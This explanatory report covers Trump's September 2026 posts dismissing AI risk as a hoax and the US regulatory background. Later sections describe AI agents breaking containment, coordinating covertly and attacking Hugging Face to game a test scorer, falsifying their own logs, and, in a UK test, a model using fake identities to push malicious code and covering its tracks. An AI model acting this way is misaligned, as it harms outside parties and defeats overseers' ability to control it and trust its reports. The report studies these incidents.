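# Trump's "SICK conspiracy" posts on AI and his rejection of new AI regulation in September 2026

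## US policy on AI before September 2026

On September 14, 2026, US President Donald Trump called fears of artificial intelligence (AI) a hoax in posts on Truth Social, his media company's social network. He wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and rejected new rules for the industry. He was responding to the heads of three American AI companies, who had asked for slower development and more government oversight. By then, his administration had spent about twenty months removing rules for AI developers and trying to stop states from adding their own.

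### Terms and people

An AI model is a computer program whose behavior comes from training on very large amounts of data rather than from rules written by hand. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Legislators need a measurable way to define frontier models in law, and some use the amount of computation that goes into training. The White House fought one such bill, from a Republican state legislator, even though it covered only companies that use at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train a model and capped penalties at $1 million (The Next Web, 2026).

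An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using software tools and with little human direction, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent might, for example, read a company's code, change it, run it, look at the errors and try again. An agent that goes wrong can therefore do damage directly, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

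Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Nobody has a reliable general method for it. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service described it as an open research problem.

Guardrails are rules or technical limits meant to keep AI from doing harm. People use the word for laws that bind companies, for voluntary company practices such as testing a model before release, and for safeguards in the model itself, such as training it to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Someone can favor one of these and oppose another.

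A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers. AI developers need data centers to train models and to run them for customers. The largest ones use so much electricity that they have become a political issue for people who live nearby.

Several people besides Trump recur in this report. Dario Amodei is a co-founder and the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Elon Musk heads Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI. Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of the chips used in AI data centers. JD Vance, Trump's vice president, is a former venture capitalist.

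### From Biden's order to the AI Action Plan

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government, and the next president can cancel it. The Congressional Research Service counted over 100 specific tasks that Biden's order gave to more than 50 agencies. The important part for AI companies was two requirements to report information to the government, neither of which stopped a company from building or releasing anything. Biden based them on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defense. Companies developing certain powerful models had to report how they trained and tested them, and owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they held.

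Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda canceled in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In the opening section, Trump criticized diversity programs, border policy, climate policy and regulation in general, but did not mention AI.

Trump gave his reasons on AI three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He wrote that Biden-era policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and that the new aim was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to have the agencies suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of that aim. He also gave the advisers 180 days to write an action plan. At an international AI summit in Paris that February,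 Vance said the plan would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime".

The administration published the plan on July 23, 2025. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as the policy archive AGORA titles it, consists mostly of recommended tasks for federal agencies. It describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It recommends that the White House budget office work with every agency to find and repeal rules that needlessly hinder AI. It also recommends reviewing investigations begun under Biden by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection and competition regulator, in case any unduly burdened AI companies. For data centers, it proposes exemptions from environmental review, quicker permits and the use of federal land.

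America's AI Action Plan treated the risks of AI as real and described the inner workings of frontier systems as "poorly understood". It said that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behavior hard to predict and makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan recommended a program under the Pentagon's research agency to study how models work internally and how to control them, more government capacity to evaluate models, and an event at which academics would test systems for weaknesses. None of these measures would give developers new legal duties.

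The Trump administration generally favored light regulation of AI in 2025, but it was more willing to set terms when the government was the customer. America's AI Action Plan, published that July, recommended that agencies buy large language models only from developers who ensure that their systems are objective and free of "top-down ideological bias". The administration chose such exceptions according to its own concerns.

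### The order against state AI laws

States were adding AI rules while the federal government removed them. All 50 states introduced AI legislation in 2025 and 38 enacted some, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). The Action Plan was fairly mild on state regulation. It called for keeping federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, but it also said that the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws".

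Five months later Trump went a good deal further. In an order of December 11, 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he set out to achieve preemption, which means that federal law or policy overrides the laws of the states. A president cannot strike down a state law by decree, so Trump had to work through other institutions:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force within 30 days with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
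- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, as far as the law allowed, and other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state ones.
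- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.
- Two White House advisers were to draft a proposal for Congress, which could preempt state laws outright. The proposal had to leave alone state laws on child safety, on most data center matters and on a state's own use of AI.

Experts who briefed Colorado legislators in January 2026 said the order put administrative obstacles in the way of states, but that litigation was likely and could affect whether the preemption held, according to *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence* by Colorado Legislative Council Staff.

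The attorney general created the task force on schedule with a January 9 memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Colorado's AI law was the only state law Trump had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It dealt with discrimination by software that helps decide on mortgages, university admissions and job applications. Musk's xAI sued Colorado over the law on April 9, and on April 24 the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by forcing companies to correct for unintended differences between races and sexes while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Trump's order had instead emphasized interstate commerce and conflict with federal rules.

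Colorado did scale back its AI law. A federal judge paused enforcement in April 2026, and the legislature then approved a narrower replacement, according to *Congress Still Has No AI Law* (2026), from the trade publisher Distribution Strategy Group. It is hard to tell how much the December order contributed, because a Colorado task force had already recommended changes to the law in February 2025, ten months before the order. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and a broader AI law in Texas both took effect on January 1, 2026, three weeks after the order. The California act is much closer to the September 2026 dispute because it deals with the safety of frontier models.

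### The reasons for a light touch

Growth, investment and rivalry with China are themes of all these documents, usually grouped under the word "dominance". The shortest version of the argument is on the White House's *AI Action Plan* website: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards" and gain the resulting economic and security benefits. On this view, regulation slows companies down, and a slower country loses the race and the benefits of winning it.

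Trump wrote in the December order that his efforts to remove barriers had already led to "trillions of dollars" of investment across the country. He gave no breakdown, and no evidence that lighter rules, rather than the general rush into AI, had brought the money in. His more concrete argument was about cost, since fifty sets of state rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, which have fewer people to do it.

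Trump's December order referred only to "adversaries" and did not name China. The Action Plan did name China, and one of its most specific comparisons was about electricity. It said American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China had rapidly built out its grid. That comparison supports building power plants and approving data centers faster, but it has little bearing on whether developers should have to test models before releasing them.

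Similarly, the complaint about fifty sets of rules supports having one national standard but not specifically a lenient one, because a strict federal law would also rid companies of the patchwork. The case for the "minimally burdensome" standard that Trump asked for also depends on the belief that substantial rules would make the country lose its lead. Opponents of broad regulation do believe this, and the Congressional Research Service set out their case alongside two replies. Supporters of regulation expect clear rules to help the industry by reducing legal uncertainty and raising public trust. Other analysts call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one, and favor a mix of targeted rules that depends on the technology and its use.

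### No general federal statute

Congress had not settled how to regulate AI. Of the hundreds of bills mentioning AI introduced since 2017, fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, nearly half of them as provisions in spending or defense bills. The broadest, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, mainly set up offices and committees to coordinate federal research. None gave an agency broad authority over the development or use of AI. In 2025, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which targets sexually explicit images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones.

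Companies that developed or used AI were still subject to general laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection, and much of the federal government's work on AI regulation had consisted of agencies using their existing powers. But no federal statute set requirements specifically for developers of frontier models to meet before releasing them.

On March 20, 2026, the administration sent Congress the proposal that Trump had ordered in December. The trade outlet MeriTalk, in *White House Unveils National AI Policy Framework* (2026), called it "light-touch", the usual label, but the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposed some binding rules. AI services that minors are likely to use would need age checks and features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm, and new data centers would not be allowed to raise households' electricity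 bills. States would keep their general laws against fraud and their say over where data centers go.

The officials asked Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI, and to rely instead on existing agencies and industry-led standards. They wrote that states should not be allowed to regulate AI development or penalize developers when others use their models to break the law. They also wrote that national security agencies should have enough technical skill to understand what frontier models can do, and should consult the developers about any concerns.

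Congress passed none of it. By mid-August no federal framework had made it out of committee, according to The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026). A comprehensive law would need 60 votes in the Senate, and so support from both parties. The administration had taken limited action on its own. On June 2 Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary framework for government access to top models before release. The law firm Haug Partners described the order in *AI Regulation in Development?* (2026) as coming after a laissez-faire period. The administration had also used powers it already held against Anthropic.

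Midterm elections for every House seat and about a third of the Senate were due on November 3, 2026. When Trump posted on September 14, most members of Congress were days from leaving Washington until after the vote, as NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that week.

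## What Trump posted on September 14, 2026

Trump wrote at least five posts about AI on Monday, September 14, and discussed it in a phone call heard by a conference audience. He had given reporters a milder version of the same views in Ireland the day before.

### The remarks in Ireland

Warnings about AI had been in the news for most of the week. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". That prompted Amodei to publish an essay on September 12 calling for slower development, according to The New Indian Express's *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as 'negative' forces* (2026). Altman and Musk quickly agreed with him.

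Stanciuc (2026) recalled in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that Trump had already dismissed fears of human extinction that Thursday as he left Dallas. Trump had also met Altman that week on the sidelines of the Republican midterm convention in Dallas, according to an anonymous source in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), which carries the Associated Press (AP) account of the posts.

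On Sunday, September 13, reporters asked Trump about the calls for a slowdown while he was watching the Irish Open golf tournament at his resort in Doonbeg. He said the United States was leading China in AI and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins". He said "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that", then complained of "negative forces" who should not be raising the subject. According to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he did not say who these forces were.

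On Sunday, Trump conceded that guardrails were possible, but did not say whether he meant laws, company practices or safeguards in the models. He also said the warnings were about "things that won't happen", though he did not yet call them a hoax.

### Five posts and their times

Trump published the morning post at about 9:58 a.m. Eastern time, the afternoon post at about 1:33 p.m. and one of the "Hoax Buster" posts at about 4:53 p.m. These times come from the posts' ID numbers, which appear in press links. Truth Social runs on a version of Mastodon, an open-source program for social networks that encodes the time of posting in each post's ID number.

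Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) reports that Trump published three "Hoax Buster" posts in less than 20 minutes. All three must therefore fall between about 4:33 and 5:13 p.m., which was late afternoon in Washington, though people have described them as evening posts.

| Eastern time | Event | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| September 13 | Remarks to reporters in Doonbeg | "Negative forces", the lead over China |
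| September 14, about 9:58 a.m. | Morning post | The president as guardrail, Amodei, existing powers, the "SICK conspiracy" |
| About 1:33 p.m. | Afternoon post | Executives who ask for regulation, the hoax, Xi Jinping, Google in Finland |
| Before 4:52 p.m. | Phone call to Jensen Huang | Robots, China, permits for data centers |
| Between about 4:33 and 5:13 p.m. | Three "Hoax Buster" posts | "Revolutionaries", marching robots, global warming, Democrats |

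One count lists six posts by evening, which is quite possible, but press accounts give the text of only five. Hampton (2026), in *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison*, also quotes Trump warning that he could pursue "BAD" actors through the existing criminal and civil justice system. Hampton does not date the warning, so it could equally be the sixth post or come from another day.

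### The morning post

Trump began by claiming that the only "guardrails" AI needs are a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which he said the country had. Chitwood (2026), in *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*, took him to mean that he alone could keep AI safe. On Sunday, by contrast, he had said that "we" could put guardrails in place. A president is not a guardrail in any usual sense, although he can decide how the government uses its powers.

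He then wrote that his administration had stopped AI "people" from doing bad or potentially bad "things" (the quotation marks are his). His one example was "Dario (Anthropic!)", who he said was now pretending to be a "perfect little angel". He did not say what Dario Amodei had done, or what the administration had done to stop it. He could have meant either of two episodes mentioned in the AP account: the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a security risk, and a temporary government ban on one of its more advanced models.

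Trump went on to say that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. KSL treated this as the main news in *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*, ahead of his conspiracy claim.

Trump wrote that the "SICK conspiracy" was against "AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. He repeated his line about winning AI, this time in capitals. The post ended with a warning, which Raw Story's *'Traitors beware'* (2026) quotes in full: "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers, BEWARE!"

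Trump threatened conspiracy theorists within a few lines of alleging a conspiracy himself. By "conspiracy theorists" he probably meant people who spread fears about AI. "Leakers" is the most specific word in the warning, because a leaker needs inside information. Trump did not mention a particular leak. The press had already reported that his aides were urging him to announce AI rules in a prime-time address, so he may have meant his own staff. He could also have meant employees of AI companies who talk to the press.

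### The afternoon post

Trump posted the longest of the messages about three and a half hours later. He opened by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would, "if strongly implemented", drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The conservative blogger sundance (2026) reproduced the text in *Vice President JD Vance Comments on AI Frontier Companies Requesting Govt Regulation*, alongside remarks by Vance, who had also found the executives' request strange.

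Trump did not answer his question. He then dismissed the idea that AI could seize control of the world or wipe out humanity, along with "all other things bad", as a "HOAX", and compared it to four others. "RUSSIA, RUSSIA, RUSSIA" is his name for the investigations into links between Russia and his 2016 campaign. "UKRAINE, UKRAINE, UKRAINE" and "IMPEACHMENT HOAX #1" refer largely to the same events, since the House of Representatives first impeached him, in 2019, for pressing Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The fourth is his second impeachment, in 2021, after his supporters attacked the Capitol. The Senate acquitted him both times.

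Everything on that list was an accusation against Trump himself, whereas the warnings about AI were about a technology and the companies that build it, and most came from people inside those companies. The comparison groups the people who warn about AI with Trump's political opponents, whom he accused of "foul play and illegal conduct", and has little to do with what AI systems can do.

He then wrote that Xi Jinping, China's president, had "just announced" a policy of putting no obstacles in front of AI, and that Google wanted to build "a massive Plant in Finland" because it found permits too hard to get in the United States. Trump was unhappy about the Google plan and wanted the company to reconsider. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that he did not say where Xi had made the announcement and cited no statement from Google about permits. The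 week before, Google had announced a €13 billion investment in four Finnish data center sites.

Trump ended the post by claiming that AI and data centers would be the greatest engine of economic development in history, bigger than oil, gold, diamonds or the internet. He added that "brilliantly run Destructive Forces" would not stop it during his term.

### The call to Jensen Huang

Trump also called Nvidia chief Jensen Huang that day while Huang was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone so the audience could listen. The summit belongs to *All-In*, a technology and business podcast whose original hosts include David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers.

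Press accounts do not give the time of the call, but Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, had described it by 4:52 p.m. Eastern time, about a minute before the only "Hoax Buster" post with a known time. The call probably came before all three "Hoax Buster" posts, though the first could have gone up slightly before the call.

"The robots will not be taking over," Trump told Huang, and he said AI would not either. "The whole thing is a hoax." He also said more than he had that morning about who might be behind the resistance to AI. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026), he said critics were playing into the hands of people who did not want AI to happen, who could be "political people" or "could also be China". He said data centers make people and states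 wealthy, criticized states that refuse permits for them, and called AI "the oil of the next 20, 25 years".

Huang agreed with him on the phone, said Trump had seen through the complexities of the issue, and promised that every industry, company and state would win in America's AI race. He was more careful in the rest of his appearance. He rejected predictions of the end of the world as "not grounded in science", but credited Coxon with "great courage" and said companies should take whistleblowers seriously. He thought the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety.

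Huang also said that developers who think their own company is "out of control" should slow down or stop for a while. He therefore accepted that a company could have a reason to slow down, whereas Trump called the whole thing a hoax. Both men had an interest in continued building. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% that Monday as investors worried that a slowdown would reduce spending.

### The "Hoax Buster" posts

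Trump posted on Truth Social again around the time news of the call was spreading. In the first of three posts, he called AI's critics "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" and promised that people would soon find out whom they were working for. He did not say who that was, only that these people did not have the best interests of the United States in mind.

In the next post, Trump called himself the "Hoax Buster". He described the hoax as the claim that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World" and that robots would march into American cities and get rid of everyone. Amodei's warnings that weekend were about people losing control of AI systems and the use of AI in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, risks that don't depend on robots. Trump called the story wilder than the Russia hoax or "the Global Warming Scam".

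In his last post, Trump repeated the afternoon's list of hoaxes and added global warming. This time he also blamed Democrats: "These are all Radical Left Dumocrats, who never give up, but seldom win". With the midterm elections seven weeks away, he hoped that voters had "seen the light".

Global warming is the only item on the list that is not an accusation against Trump. Scientists forecast harm from it, and governments cite it as a reason to restrict an industry, so it resembles the AI warnings more closely than an impeachment does. Trump has long called it a hoax, and readers who agree with him would presumably find the comparison persuasive.

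### Five separate claims

Trump ran several claims together over the day, and some of them could be true while others are false.

The broadest claim is that the danger is invented. Calling it a hoax goes further than calling the forecasts wrong, because it means that somebody knows they are false and spreads them anyway. Trump did not say who had made them up. He was also inconsistent about what the hoax covered. Taken literally, "all other things bad" would include fraud, hacking and lost jobs, but three hours later he wrote only about AI taking over the world. In the morning he had assumed that AI companies can do harm, since his administration had stopped one of them from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The posts are consistent only if the takeover is the hoax and more ordinary harms are real.

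Trump also suggested, in the form of a question, that no industry asks for its own ruin, and he left readers to draw the conclusion. He may have meant that the executives are bad at business, which is how the AP interpreted it. The jibe about the "perfect little angel" suggests instead that he thinks they are insincere, or he may have meant that they expect to gain from the rules. These accusations differ, because an executive who secretly plans to profit from regulation is not naive about business. Trump did not identify any rule that would bankrupt a company.

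Trump answered the demand for new laws by saying that existing powers are enough. He did not name a statute, an agency or a court case. He also did not say whether the powers let the government act before an AI system does damage or only punish a company afterwards, a distinction that matters a good deal if the damage could be very large. His claim is tied to the one about a strong and smart president, because on his account the protection comes from his willingness to use the powers. He did not say what would happen under a president he considered weak.

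In the morning post, Trump said only that China was happy about the conspiracy, as any rival that gained from American mistakes would be. He went further on the phone, saying that China might be one of those who do not want AI to happen in the United States. He did not explain in either statement what it means to "win" AI. It could mean building the most capable model, selling the most chips, or having the largest share of the world's users, and a slowdown in frontier development would affect each of these differently.

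The last claim is that destructive forces are blocking data centers. As evidence, Trump cited Google's investment in Finland and the states that refuse permits that day. He treated opposition to data centers and fear of frontier models as one movement, without explaining the connection. Somebody who objects to a nearby data center may have no opinion about AI taking over the world, and Amodei and Altman run companies that need data centers to operate.

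### Who the conspirators were

Trump described his opponents differently almost every time. He called them "negative forces" on Sunday, then traitors and leakers, then "Destructionists" and "Deviants". He then said they might be political people or China, later called them revolutionaries working for someone he did not name, and finally called them Democrats. Amodei was the only individual he named in the morning post, and Trump accused him of pretending to be good, not of belonging to the conspiracy. Trump did not say how the conspirators had supposedly coordinated or what they had done that was illegal.

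The idea of foreign involvement had been around for some months. In June, Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate "foreign influence efforts" behind opposition to data centers, and alleged a network led by the Chinese Communist Party. On September 16, two days after the posts, the department published a notice reminding citizens and noncitizens that anyone who carries out public activity as an agent of a foreign power must register with the government. Penalties include up to five years in prison.

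Hampton reported on September 24 that the journalist Ken Klippenstein had connected the notice to Trump's posts and argued that its real targets were ordinary Americans. That is an inference from the timing. Justice Department officials did not mention AI, data centers or any particular protest in the notice, and they wrote that the department protects the right to express opinions in public.

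## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and the claim that AI danger is a hoax

Two months before Trump's posts, several hundred of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, 2026, and in September Amodei cited it as one of his two reasons for wanting slower development.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. In each ExploitGym task, an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have cut it off from other agents and the internet. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, which they had not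 intended.

Most of what is publicly known about the agents' conduct comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They found that agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On July 8 one of these agents set up a message board inside a shared software system that OpenAI had not meant for communication. More than 50 agents found it within a few hours. By July 13 about 1,200 had used it and sent over 70,000 messages and files.

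The attack began on July 11, after one agent had found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems and another had confirmed it. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in, about 700 in all. Many of their runs ended early on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual filters against hacking.

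METR could read the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. According to these, the agents were trying to get a passing grade. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but expected the automatic scorer to check their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They went into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully days earlier without going into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for the answers to the test, but METR considers that a lesser motive, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

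The agents also organized themselves to a degree that surprised people who study this. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others recruited agents that had almost run out of budget and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but give the group information. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined the attack, even though they recognized that it was outside their task and unethical. At least one declined, and a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, asked for its name so that people could honor it.

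At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. When METR found a stated reason, it was always to fool the scorer, not people.

The damage was small. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

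METR disclosed the limits of its inquiry. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, June 26 to July 13. This excluded the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used in training since May, and a break-in at OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR said it had mentioned every important redaction. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators had six days on site to review about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found the model unreliable and could not rule out that it had misled them. A LessWrong commenter called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the kind of access that federal investigators get after a plane crash.

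These limits make details such as motives and percentages uncertain, but OpenAI and Hugging Face both confirm that the attack happened.

### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had its own incident later that month while testing seven models on simulated computer networks, where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full capabilities.

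On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the test within an hour and reviewed all 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they counted 19 actions against real people and organizations, nearly all by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
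| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. But AISI wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being vigilant.

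AISI accepted part of the blame. It had not told the agents to stay off the internet or to leave real people alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to solve within the intended limits. But Mythos 5 also behaved this way in runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

In August, AISI could not say whether Mythos 5 knew that the people it targeted were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model had referred to its targets as "personas" in its reasoning, which suggests that it took them for part of the exercise. AISI's researchers then replayed the scenario many times in simulation, and the paper reports that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it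 directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. These findings considerably weaken the case that Mythos 5 innocently mistook real people for simulated ones, although a replay in simulation is not the same as the original event.

Anthropic's first statement, in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), was fairly general and called for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* later attributed this incident and earlier ones in the company's own testing to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions. The company paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring, according to eWeek's *Anthropic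 Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", a phrase that Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes in its opening.

### Have AI agents done harm that nobody asked for?

Trump's hoax claim covers at least three propositions that need different evidence: that AI agents have already done harmful things nobody asked for, that more capable agents could cause a catastrophe, and that AI could end humanity.

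It is true that AI has already caused harm. Besides the two July cases, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access to it. Scientific American reported Meta's disclosure that one of its models had exploited a weakness at another company after a similar error.

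It is hard to see who could have made all this up, because the companies' own disclosures embarrassed them and outsiders confirmed important parts. Hugging Face investigated the intrusion into its own systems. GitHub, which hosts the open-source project in the UK case, confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service.

A more serious objection is that these were human mistakes. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together quite different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said. The software developer Simon Willison was most surprised that AISI had run its agents without restricting their network access.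 But Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the AI testing group Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice".

The harm required both the companies' errors and the models' behavior. Martin is right about monitoring, and better containment would probably have prevented most of the damage. The companies' mistakes let the agents reach real targets, but they don't explain why the agents attacked them. ExploitGym's instructions allowed only one way of solving each task, and the agents put enormous effort into getting around that restriction.

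Sceptics can point to evidence that agents rarely behave like this. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no incident as serious as the four it already knew about. This is weaker evidence than the total suggests, because only about 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look, and a model without internet access has few chances to attack outsiders. The rate also depends heavily on circumstances. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs in the UK test, and nearly every agent on OpenAI's message board joined an attack that was already under way.

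### Could more capable agents cause a catastrophe?

Nothing that happened in July was a catastrophe, so this proposition rests on extrapolation. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out a three-step plan for slowing development, contains the best-known example. Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a single controller. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

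That forecast assumes that capabilities keep growing at the recent pace, that the agents are about as badly aligned as those in July, and that developers do not put the necessary guardrails in place. It covers what a swarm would be able to do, not whether one will do it. The period he named runs from March to September 2027, so in December 2026 it was still too early to tell whether he was right.

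July's events support the forecast's claim about misalignment much better than its claim about capability. The agents ignored the limits of their task, recruited each other and kept going for days, which is the misalignment Amodei had in mind. But they showed nothing close to the ability to take over the internet. They never found the general way around the scorer they were looking for, some of their joint projects broke down into conflicts, and Hugging Face shut them out.

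Jensen Huang has dismissed doomsday predictions as unscientific and, according to ABC News, described the risks of AI as overblown. A stronger sceptical argument is that all of these incidents happened during hacking tests, in which models were told to break into systems, usually with their filters off and sometimes with tasks that could not be solved. AISI itself cautioned that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions and had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The agents' actions were aimed at scoring well on the tests rather than gaining power. Companies can now fix the tests, monitor them and train the next models differently, as they do after any other security failure. On this view, Amodei is extrapolating from an embarrassing accident to dangers that depend on a capability that does not exist yet.

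There are decent replies to most of this. A swarm can do damage without seeking power. These agents attacked Hugging Face, whose only connection to their task was that it might hold clues about the grading. AISI (2026) argued in its October follow-up that the behavior matters beyond testing because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

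The main question is whether companies can train the problem away, and early results conflict. AISI found in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that OpenAI's newer model made such attacks more often than its two predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. By contrast, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model, according to eWeek. But AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer Claude models did better, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported. The cause could be better training, or it could be that the models more often realize they are being tested, in which case the improvement might not carry over to real use. Even if it does carry over, a 30% rate is far too high to leave such a model unsupervised.

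So it is reasonable to infer from a known fault and growing capabilities that a catastrophe is possible. The 6-to-12-month timetable is much less well supported, because it depends on how fast capabilities grow and how quickly developers and defenders respond, and the July incidents provide little evidence about either.

### Could AI end humanity?

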